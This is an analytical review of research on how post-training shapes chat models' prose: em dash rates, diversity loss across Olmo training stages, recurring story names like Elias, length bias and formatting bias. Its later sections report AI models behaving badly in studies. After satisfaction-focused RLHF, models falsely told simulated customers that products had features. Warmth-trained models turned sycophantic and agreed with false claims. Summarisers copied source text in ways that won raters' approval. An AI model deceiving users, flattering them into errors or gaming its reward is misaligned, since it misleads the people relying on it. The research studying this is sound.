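GPT-4.1 used 3.9 em dashes per 1,000 words even when told not to use any. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range. The models also differ too much for a single account of "AI style". Mahapatra, who used a broader corpus as his human baseline and included several small models, found that models used em dashes at an average of 18% of the human rate.

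The explanation for these measured rates is mostly inference. Freeburg didn't count dashes in any training corpus and had no data on whether raters prefer text with em dashes. The em dash also isn't part of markdown's syntax. He cites a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged adjusting the em dash's frequency in ChatGPT in response to users' preferences. That suggests developers can control the habit, but it isn't evidence that the habit began with ratings.

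The only direct comparison of a base model with its tuned version goes against the idea that tuning amplifies em dash use. Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words before tuning and none in 9,241 words afterwards. If both versions used them at the same rate, there would be about a one in twenty chance of all four appearing in the base model's text. Freeburg takes the four dashes as evidence of a latent tendency that Meta's tuning suppressed and OpenAI's amplified. He admits that this theory is hard to refute if it can explain both a high rate and a rate of zero.

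Freeburg says instructions to avoid markdown don't affect em dashes because the models treat them as punctuation. But when given these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped nearly all of its em dashes without being told to. Claude may associate em dashes with markdown, or the phrase "flowing prose" in the instructions may have suggested a different style.

Freeburg discusses two rival explanations for models' heavy use of em dashes. The writer Sean Goedecke has suggested that models picked up the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books, which used many of them. The other explanation is that raters may think em dashes sound educated. The large differences between models, and the drop from 10.6 in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 1.4 in GPT-5.4, suggest that developers' choices matter more than anything all models share. Those choices include the pretraining data and the SFT examples, so the differences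 don't show that raters were responsible.

### Which stage changed the language

Reinhart and colleagues suggest that human preferences, perhaps as a side effect of other goals, explain the difference between the base and tuned Llama models. But they measured only the combined effect of post-training, so the supervised fine-tuning examples or safety training could be responsible instead.

*Not X, but When* (2026) compared models released after different stages of training to study a construction that chat models overuse in Mandarin. It tested twelve open releases from five model families, with base and SFT versions of all five and DPO versions of two. These releases and a group of commercial models received the same 1,061 prompts. The commercial models used the construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 for human writers, but ten of the twelve open releases used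 it less than 0.5 times. SFT and DPO alone don't seem to cause the overuse, so it probably comes from something about the commercial models' data, size or training. Findings about how tuning changed an open model may therefore not apply to the products most people use.

### Base models that have learned from chatbots

Measuring the effect of tuning against a base model also assumes that the base model's style came from people. That was reasonable for davinci-002, but the web now contains a great deal of chatbot text. If a new base model learns "delve into" from pages that ChatGPT wrote, researchers who compare it with its tuned version will attribute the phrase to pretraining, even if OpenAI's post-training first made it common. They would then underestimate how much tuning has shaped the language of chat models as a whole.

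Chatbot text may already have influenced the style of Llama 3.1 8B. According to Mahapatra, "delve into" appears about 178 times as often in the base version's output as in the Pile, an older collection of training text. But he asked the model to write about assorted topics, while the Pile contains many kinds of document where the phrase would be out of place, and this mismatch could explain part of the excess. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style in the benchmark by Milička and colleagues, so chatbot text can't have changed its style much by 2024.

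The influence may be greater in newer models, because people's writing is changing too. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a rise in em dashes in medical preprints at the start of the chatbot era. Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models are making writing styles more alike, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Removing chatbot-written pages from the training data would not remove this indirect influence. A cleaner test would be to train two base models on the same mixture of sources, limiting one to text from before ChatGPT's release, and then give both identical post-training.

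## Where variety in creative writing is lost

To find out which stage of post-training makes a model's writing less varied, researchers need the versions between the base model and the finished one. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these versions and the training data for its Olmo models, so outsiders can sample stories after each stage and search the data for whatever the model has started to repeat.

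### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries and stories. They deleted the Think models' reasoning so that only the final answers counted.

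Their main measure is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, which runs from 0 for answers with the same meaning to about 1 for unrelated ones. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
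| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Both lines end with about a third of the base model's variety, but they lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues think the SFT data explains the difference. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million answers by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it picked up their habits, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct line's examples came from more sources, including several OpenAI models.

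The 38% is the net loss after two rounds of SFT, because the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT model rather than from the base model. The line first lost 62% and then regained 24 points. Broader examples can bring back variety that narrower ones removed, but nobody knows how much the Instruct examples would have removed from the base model.

The DPO figures are also weak evidence about human taste. About 200,000 of the Think line's preference pairs came from Delta Learning, a method that pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and labels the stronger model's answer as better. The Instruct line's roughly 260,000 pairs draw on the same pool of prompts and add longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. The 23% loss therefore comes from tuning on largely synthetic preferences.

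### What 2.6 kinds of story means

For stories, Karouzos and colleagues used WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit, and reported a Vendi score, which estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. To calculate it for K answers, they put the similarity of every pair in a K by K table, divide the table by K and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_K, which add up to 1. The score is

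exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Sixteen identical stories score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. A set with eight copies of one story and eight of an unrelated one scores 2.

The base model scored 6.9, and both finished models scored about 2.6. The lower score fits two or three stories told repeatedly and a set of different but very similar stories equally well. Sixteen different stories with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score about 2.7, and the finished models' stories had an average similarity of about 0.8.

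The wording of the stories became more varied even as their meanings grew more alike. In the Think line, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only repeated phrases would have missed this narrowing. The base model may have scored low on phrasing because it got stuck in loops, as base models often do at low sampling temperatures.

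An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no reward for good stories. These versions kept almost all of the base model's variety on story prompts, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's in only about half of the comparisons.

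### Less varied than the base model, or than people?

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) also found the largest drop in variety at SFT, in the older Olmo 2. It measured variety without embeddings, by showing a second base model several answers to a prompt and testing how well it predicted the next one, since similar answers make each other easier to predict. The score multiplies how unpredictable that answer remained by how plausible the text was, so that gibberish doesn't count as variety. On 39 prompts chosen to invite many different answers, the score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.369 after SFT, 0.312 after DPO and 0.303 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for a little under two thirds of the fall and DPO for about a third. The answers stopped at 100 tokens, so for stories the score mostly measures variety in the openings.

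Unlike those two studies, *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human writers. The researchers gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of published stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*. They then measured how much the style varied from story to story, with the variation in the human endings set to 1. The base model scored 6.03. After SFT it scored 0.84, after DPO 0.49 and after reinforcement learning 0.52.

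SFT again removed the most variety, but the base model had been six times as varied as the magazine's authors, so its level of variety isn't a good target. After SFT the model was only slightly less varied than they were. DPO caused most of the drop below the human level, lowering variety by another 0.35. DPO also caused most of the loss when the model continued the same opening five times. Variation among the continuations fell to 83% of the base model's after SFT, then to around 40% after DPO.

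The DPO step is also a cleaner comparison than the SFT step. The base model received only the raw opening, while the later versions received it with an instruction in chat format, so the change from base to SFT includes the effect of a different prompt. Whether SFT or preference tuning caused more of the loss therefore depends partly on whether the loss is measured from the base model or from human writing. Li and colleagues didn't examine the preference data, so they can't say whose taste, if anyone's, the effect of DPO reflects.

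### The lighthouse stories

A striking example of sameness in recent models is a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five minimal prompts, such as "Write a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse" (51.2% of stories), "keeper" (48.1%) and "Elias" (26.5%). The other words include the names Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker and librarian. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

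Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in recent novels and in OLMo 3's training data, using a classifier to pick out the fiction. These are some of the rates per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
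| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in pretraining, but still far rarer than in the models' output. The share of stories containing any of the 11 words also rises through post-training, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

That rise could point to preference tuning as the cause, but it has other possible explanations. Most of the stories with these words are in the SFT data (2,092, against 548 in the DPO data). The prompts also differ. Most of the SFT stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, while much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, whose characters already have names. More importantly, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted story in each preference pair. DPO pushes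 a model toward the name Elias only if it appears more often in accepted stories than in rejected ones, and they don't report that comparison.

One possible explanation is that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, both plentiful in the post-training stories, and that wholesome tales about clockmakers are left. The paper that proposes this leaves it for others to test. This explanation could account for why models avoid fan fiction, but not for why they so often set stories in a lighthouse rather than on a farm or in a school.

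### Can tuning sharpen a preference for something rare?

According to the typicality-bias theory, preference tuning exaggerates whatever the base model already favours. The models' use of the name Elias seems to be a counterexample, because the name is rare in both novels and web fiction. If tuning favoured names that are common in pretraining text, the models should choose a more common one.

The best reply is that the theory concerns the probability of an answer given a prompt, not the frequency of a word across a whole corpus. A model that receives "Write a story" in a chat window draws most heavily on the closest examples in its training data. These are stories that assistants wrote for users who gave no details, and Elias may be a leading name in them. The name doesn't have to be common, because sharpening favours the most probable option even if its probability is only a few percent.

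A rough calculation shows that preference tuning could produce these numbers even from a low starting rate. Suppose that after SFT a model uses one of the 11 words in 3% of its stories, in line with its examples. Tuning would have to multiply the odds by about 244 to reach 88.3%. In the idealised formula for preference tuning, with β at 0.05, this takes a reward gap of only 0.27, which judges would produce by choosing such stories 57% of the time. The calculation doesn't explain why judges would like these words, and the other three companies' data and settings are unknown.

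More direct evidence of sharpening comes from outside fiction. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers were the most evenly spread, though 7 was already the most common. Every tuned version gave 7 more often, and Meta's chat version gave it most of the time. Among the tuned versions, the one trained with only SFT had the most even spread.

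ChatGPT's jokes may have a similar history. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting found that ChatGPT repeated the same few puns. They suspected that the model hadn't invented them, partly because the jokes were so polished. This is consistent with the model learning the puns in pretraining and later training narrowing its output to a few of them. But they had no access to ChatGPT's base model, so they couldn't check which puns it already favoured.

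An early study of fiction suggests that RLHF alone doesn't always produce this much repetition. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, asking for narrators of different backgrounds. The first model had only instruction tuning, the second also had RLHF, and the third, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had further training for conversation. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated the same material, such as a character called Amara, whatever narrator Hamilton requested. Software detected no recurring topic in most of the second model's stories. OpenAI changed more than one thing between these models, so the extra conversational training is only a possible cause of the repetition.

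Elias and Elara have since replaced Amara as favourites, though the particular name may not matter much. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* studied 20 models in four languages and found that two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. When the researchers banned the known favourites, the models settled on new ones. A sharpened distribution would produce this result, because removing the most likely name leaves most of the probability on the next few.

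Less likely options survive in finished models, but ordinary sampling rarely reaches them. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They also found many sensible next words far down models' rankings, mixed in with words that made no sense. Raising the temperature makes these rare words more likely, sensible and nonsensical alike. When the researchers restricted the first two tokens of each answer to options that an AI judge had marked as sensible, the average difference between answers rose from 0.25 to 0.40, so much of the variety was still there.

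This evidence doesn't settle where the name Elias came from. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished OLMo, but its earlier versions are public, and anyone could generate a thousand stories with each. If Elias is already the most common name after SFT and DPO widens its lead, the sharpening account is right about preference tuning, and the SFT examples probably introduced the name. If Elias overtakes other names only during DPO, something in the preferences must favour it specifically. The first outcome seems more likely, given how many of the examples are in the SFT data.

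### The same answers from different companies

The lighthouse stories came from four developers' models, and other kinds of answer overlap in a similar way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

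These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. Two people who describe the same phone case will also use many of the same words. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the original data. They sorted the answers to each request by main idea and compared only answers with different ideas. Depending on how they sorted, 20% or 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore more alike than a shared topic requires, but the difference is much smaller than in the comparison with unrelated requests.

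Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When an AI model labelled 2,150 of the original answers, the river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%. One metaphor dominated and the others were rare, so the answers were more repetitive than the original description implies. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

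Nobody knows how many people would have compared time to a river, which has been a standard image since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online survey but dropped it because they suspected most of the answers came from chatbots.

Jiang and colleagues do not establish why different models write alike. Human raters at different companies could share tastes, but the models are also trained on much of the same web text. A metaphor that one model favours could also spread when developers train another model on its answers, as they did with Olmo 3.

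### Fewer stories, or fewer bad ones?

Some of a base model's variety is just bad writing. A model that wanders off the subject in sixteen directions will look very diverse, but a good editor would cut most of that variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore count variety only among answers that are good enough. They check generated programs by running them and use AI judges for prose. According to Karouzos and colleagues, they found that preference-tuned models keep more variety among good answers. Suppose a base model writes sixteen unrelated stories, of which two hold together, and a tuned model writes sixteen readable ones that amount to three distinct stories. The base model is about five times as diverse by a raw count, but the tuned model gives a reader three distinct readable stories instead of two.

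Karouzos and colleagues tested this idea on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring how much of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% for instructions with formatting rules and around 60% for maths. It was 38% for one set of programming problems and below 10% for another, where the variety lost in tuning was mostly mistakes. They couldn't make the same calculation for stories, which have no correct answer. The 97% win rate suggests that many of the base model's stories were poor, but pairwise comparisons don't measure how much a model's stories repeat one another.

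Li and colleagues argue that tuning doesn't act like a strict editor. One of their reasons is that the finished model's fiction differs from human fiction more than the base model's does, in the opposite direction. Their own figures don't support this. Conflict was the main emotion in about 47% of the base model's sentences, 20% of the human ones and 7.5% of the finished model's, so the finished model was closer to human fiction. For neutral sentences, the two models were about equally far off. Li and colleagues' better argument is that the finished model departed further from *The New Yorker*'s professionally edited stories than from two collections of amateur fiction. Its continuations of all three had almost the same style, whereas an editor would presumably treat a literary story differently from a hobbyist's.

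The quality argument is also weaker when the competing answers are equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the ratings among answers of similar quality. This is partly because any correlation shrinks when the ratings barely differ. But a reward model still gives such answers different scores, and preference tuning can turn those small differences into large differences in how often the model gives each answer, reducing variety without any improvement that readers would notice.

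West and Potts had three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the base model and two tuned ones, write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each subject, people compared five poems from each model, in separate sets of comparisons for originality, pleasantness and preference. The base model won for originality on all four subjects, which would happen by chance about one time in 81 if the three models were equal. It won on no subject for pleasantness and on one for preference. Its most original coffee poem was about adenosine and synapses, while the tuned models wrote about morning and rich aromas.

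The contest format helps an erratic writer, because only the best of five poems has to win. The base model's typical poem did badly, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across all the poems, preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Four subjects are too few for these numbers to be precise, but ratings like these would do little to train a reward model to favour the adenosine poem, even though the raters recognised it as the most original.

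## Training runs that change the feedback

A model's intermediate versions can show when a style appeared, but the data, the training method and often the prompt format all change between versions. Researchers who train the models themselves can keep most of these fixed and change the feedback. They have asked raters to favor cheerfulness, rewarded only length, and added a few hundred biased pairs to a dataset, each time checking how the model's writing changed.

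### Asking raters for a cheerful tone

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human choices to teach a model a tone, three years before ChatGPT. They took a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, trained it further on books, and had it continue short book passages for 24 tokens. Contractors picked the best of four continuations of each passage, looking for "positive and happy" writing in one run and "vividly descriptive" writing in another. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and tuned GPT-2 to score highly on it, with a KL penalty.

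When the model was tuned on about 5,000 choices per style, contractors preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 10,000 or 20,000 choices made little difference. The choices were noisy, and when the researchers judged cheerfulness themselves, they agreed with the contractors' pick only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A reward model can average out a lot of disagreement between raters if they share an overall preference.

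In another run, the reward came from a classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews. Contractors preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of passages.

In one published example, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continues with ordinary dialogue. In all three samples from the model tuned to sound cheerful, the policeman smiles, and in one his eyes twinkle. Three samples are too few to measure variety, but a smile reliably sounds happy within 24 tokens, so one would expect tuning to overuse it.

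During the cheerful run, the researchers adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at about 10, measured in natural logarithms, so a typical continuation was e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable under the tuned model as under the original. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token. Modest changes in the probability of each token can therefore produce a marked change in tone.

The same firm's contractors supplied both the training choices and the final verdicts, so the 88% shows that the model learned what these raters liked. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". It did little harm here, because the researchers wanted happy writing. It was more of a problem in the other half of the study, where they trained models to write summaries. The tuned models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.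 Contractors still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy.

Tuning produced much less copying, at 6% and 30%, when the researchers started from a model that had already learned to summarise from examples. The same kind of feedback can therefore produce quite different behaviour, depending on what the model was likely to write before tuning.

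### How much a reward for length can explain

RLHF often made models' answers longer, though most projects didn't ask for this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from the added length. They tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, and Stack uses upvotes on technical answers. The researchers who built RLCD prompted a model to write one good answer and one bad one, so its labels are automatic.

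They then repeated the runs with the reward model replaced by a rule:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|.

The reward depends only on an answer's length and is highest when the answer reaches the target length L, set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the data. A panel of AI judges designed to imitate human raters compared the trained models with the SFT models they started from.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
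| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens before and after ordinary RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The researchers got the second row by comparing answers of similar length from before and after tuning. On WebGPT, almost none of the improvement in reward remained.

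The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models, but this could reflect a flaw in the judging, because AI judges often favour long answers. The last row helps to check this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens, while the answers from length-only training averaged 118. Yet the judges preferred the trained answers to ordinary SFT answers more often than they preferred the longest-of-eight answers to ordinary ones, so training must have improved something besides length.

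Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty raised the win rates for length-only training. A model can lengthen an answer most easily by repeating itself, but the starting model would rarely write such text, so the penalty discourages repetition more than added detail. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though the rate on Stack barely changed. The experiment therefore gives more reason to criticize the reward models, which hardly beat a rule about length, than the longer answers.

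The original preferences for length were fairly mild. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. The reward models learned little from most training pairs, and the pairs they learned to predict confidently were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won. The reward models therefore exaggerated the preference for length before reinforcement learning began.

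When the researchers balanced the Stack pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, tuning shortened the answers from 203 tokens to 148. This is good evidence that an imbalance in the preferences had made answers longer under ordinary RLHF. The AI judges preferred the shorter answers to the ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, answers still grew longer after balancing, and the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

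In later runs, preference tuning didn't always make answers longer. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes length and reward rising together early in training. But in *Back to Basics* (2024), Llama models tuned on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data gave answers averaging 104 tokens after DPO and 16 after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Singhal and colleagues had used. PPO's text was also less fluent, by a standard measure, than that of several simpler methods, so that run may just have gone badly.

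### Variety before and after RLHF

Both of these studies tracked traits that appear in a single answer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) instead compared sets of answers from 7-billion-parameter Llama models after SFT and after RLHF. One pair of models summarised Reddit posts and the other followed general instructions. The researchers trained the reward models for both on human choices and set β to 0.05, the value in the earlier worked example.

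The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured how many distinct phrases the answers contained, how far apart their embeddings were, and how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied one another. They also measured the variety of a set containing one answer to each prompt, to test whether a model writes in much the same way whatever the request.

RLHF substantially reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. It also reduced variety across answers to different prompts, though less and only on some measures. However, the RLHF models performed better than the SFT models on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, as judged by GPT-4. Since the RLHF models started from the SFT models, neither pretraining nor the SFT examples can explain the difference between them.

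Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) complicate this with a partial replication, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They applied PPO, DPO and two other preference-tuning methods to the same size of Llama model. When they averaged three measures of variety, the methods scored about the same, though the embedding measure on its own still showed a drop from SFT. The replication is only partial because they altered the measure based on contradiction and implication and mixed safety examples into the training data. Averaging may also hide a real change. In Olmo 3's stories, for example, phrasing became more varied while meaning became less varied, so an average of the two could have shown no loss.

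*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF reduced variety in most tests on newer Llama and Qwen models, which is closer to the original result. The Llama models produced more varied output than Qwen models of similar size, so variety depends on the choice of model as well as the tuning.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with those for Olmo 3, which lost most of its variety during SFT. Kirk and colleagues' main comparison was between SFT and RLHF, so it doesn't cover the variety SFT had already removed from the base model. Their summarisation model had also learned from about 120,000 human-written summaries, which should leave more variety for preference tuning to remove than the model-written answers used to train Olmo 3. The results also depend on what researchers count as variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the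 fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based tuning have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished answers.

### How few biased pairs it takes

The preference for length was slight but present across a whole dataset. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how little biased data could create a preference for a format. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every pair containing the format being studied. Then they added a small number of artificial pairs. The two answers in each pair were the same except that one used the format (bold text or a list), and that answer was always labelled as the better one. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 further pairs of the same kind.

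| Artificial pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about a hundred pairs or fewer. In real preference data, a hundred scattered choices by a rater who likes lists would have a weaker effect, because the answers would also differ in many other ways. But when nothing else in the data bears on a trait, a few consistent examples can determine how the reward model scores it. This could apply to humour, which rarely differs between the answers in public preference datasets. One annotator with firm views on jokes might have a lot of influence, though nobody seems to have tested this.

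The researchers then used four of these reward models to tune a Llama 3 chat model with DPO. Bold text and lists became more common with all four, including the reward model trained without artificial pairs. That model scored answers almost the same with or without lists when everything else was equal. Answers with lists may have scored well for other reasons, such as being more complete, and deleting formatted pairs from the training data wouldn't prevent that.

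Repeated training increased formatting further. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers after each round, the reward model scores them, and training continues on the new pairs. One round on 20,000 prompts made formatting about as common as basic DPO did on 60,000, and later rounds increased it again. PPO, in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training, also led to more formatting than basic DPO.

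One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model after each round, so the KL penalty measured only how far the model had moved in the current round. In the idealised formula, three such rounds with the same reward model are equivalent to one round with β divided by three. In the earlier example with β at 0.05, the favoured wording would rise from 43% of answers after the first round to about 97% after the third.

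*From Lists to Emojis* also includes some evidence on tone. When two answers differed in only one feature, GPT-4 Turbo chose the one with emojis 87% of the time, the one with exclamation marks 80.5% of the time and the one with an affirmative tone 89% of the time. People voting in Chatbot Arena also tended to favour exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but less strongly, and they didn't share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for emojis. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Arena answers differ in many ways. Still, a chat model that uses emojis throughout its answers may have learned to do so from an AI judge.

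Deleting all the formatted pairs removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. A better remedy split the reward into one part for format and another for everything else, and penalized any correlation between the second part and the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test.

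### When the reward is a satisfied customer

Readers can easily see and discount formatting. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a less visible change, in how much an answer's wording conveys. They took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth. They compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that aimed at users' immediate satisfaction.

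The main test was a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. The assistant had some or all of each product's details, while the customer could see only the price and had to ask about the rest. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a reported increase of 48%. Empty rhetoric, which is fluent, persuasive language that adds no information, rose by 39.8%. An example is describing a red car as combining "style, charm, and adventure".

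The model also made more false claims. When it had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it said the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it still said the product had it in 11.8% of cases before and 67.9% afterwards. Customers may therefore have been more satisfied because they were told the cheap television had everything they wanted, rather than because they enjoyed the flowery language.

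Liang and colleagues also estimated how each kind of language affected the quality of customers' purchases. The most harmful kind after RLHF was "paltering", or saying things that are true but misleading, and its estimated harm nearly doubled. Empty rhetoric did no measurable harm before or after RLHF, so the gushing style mostly accompanied the harm rather than causing it.

An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, identified the empty rhetoric. People often disagree about such labels, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18 across the four kinds of language. The judge's labels matched the majority's in 70 to 90% of cases, which is reasonable for an average over many sentences but not for labeling individual ones.

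Outside the shop, the increases were much smaller. Empty rhetoric rose by about 9.4% in 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, and by about 6.1% on political questions. A shop where customers can't check anything is close to a worst case, since nothing penalizes the assistant for a pleasing answer. The study also didn't include a run with a different reward, such as one for purchases that customers remained happy with, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding satisfaction from other effects of the tuning. It also doesn't distinguish ratings by people from ratings by simulated customers. The results are better evidence about what happens when developers reward immediate satisfaction than about human taste in prose.

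### Training for warmth on rewritten answers

Researchers can also change the tone directly and see what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five chat models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, using supervised fine-tuning on rewritten answers rather than RLHF.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to be warmer while preserving its meaning and accuracy, then trained the models on the rewritten answers. They tracked warmth by using a small language model to test whether a text was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

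They then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a sad user says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the effect on plain questions.

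Four checks make it more likely that warmth itself was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length left an effect of 6.99 points.
- Three models trained on cold, direct rewrites of the same answers ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.
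- Asking for warmth in the system prompt, with no training, also raised error rates, though less and less consistently.

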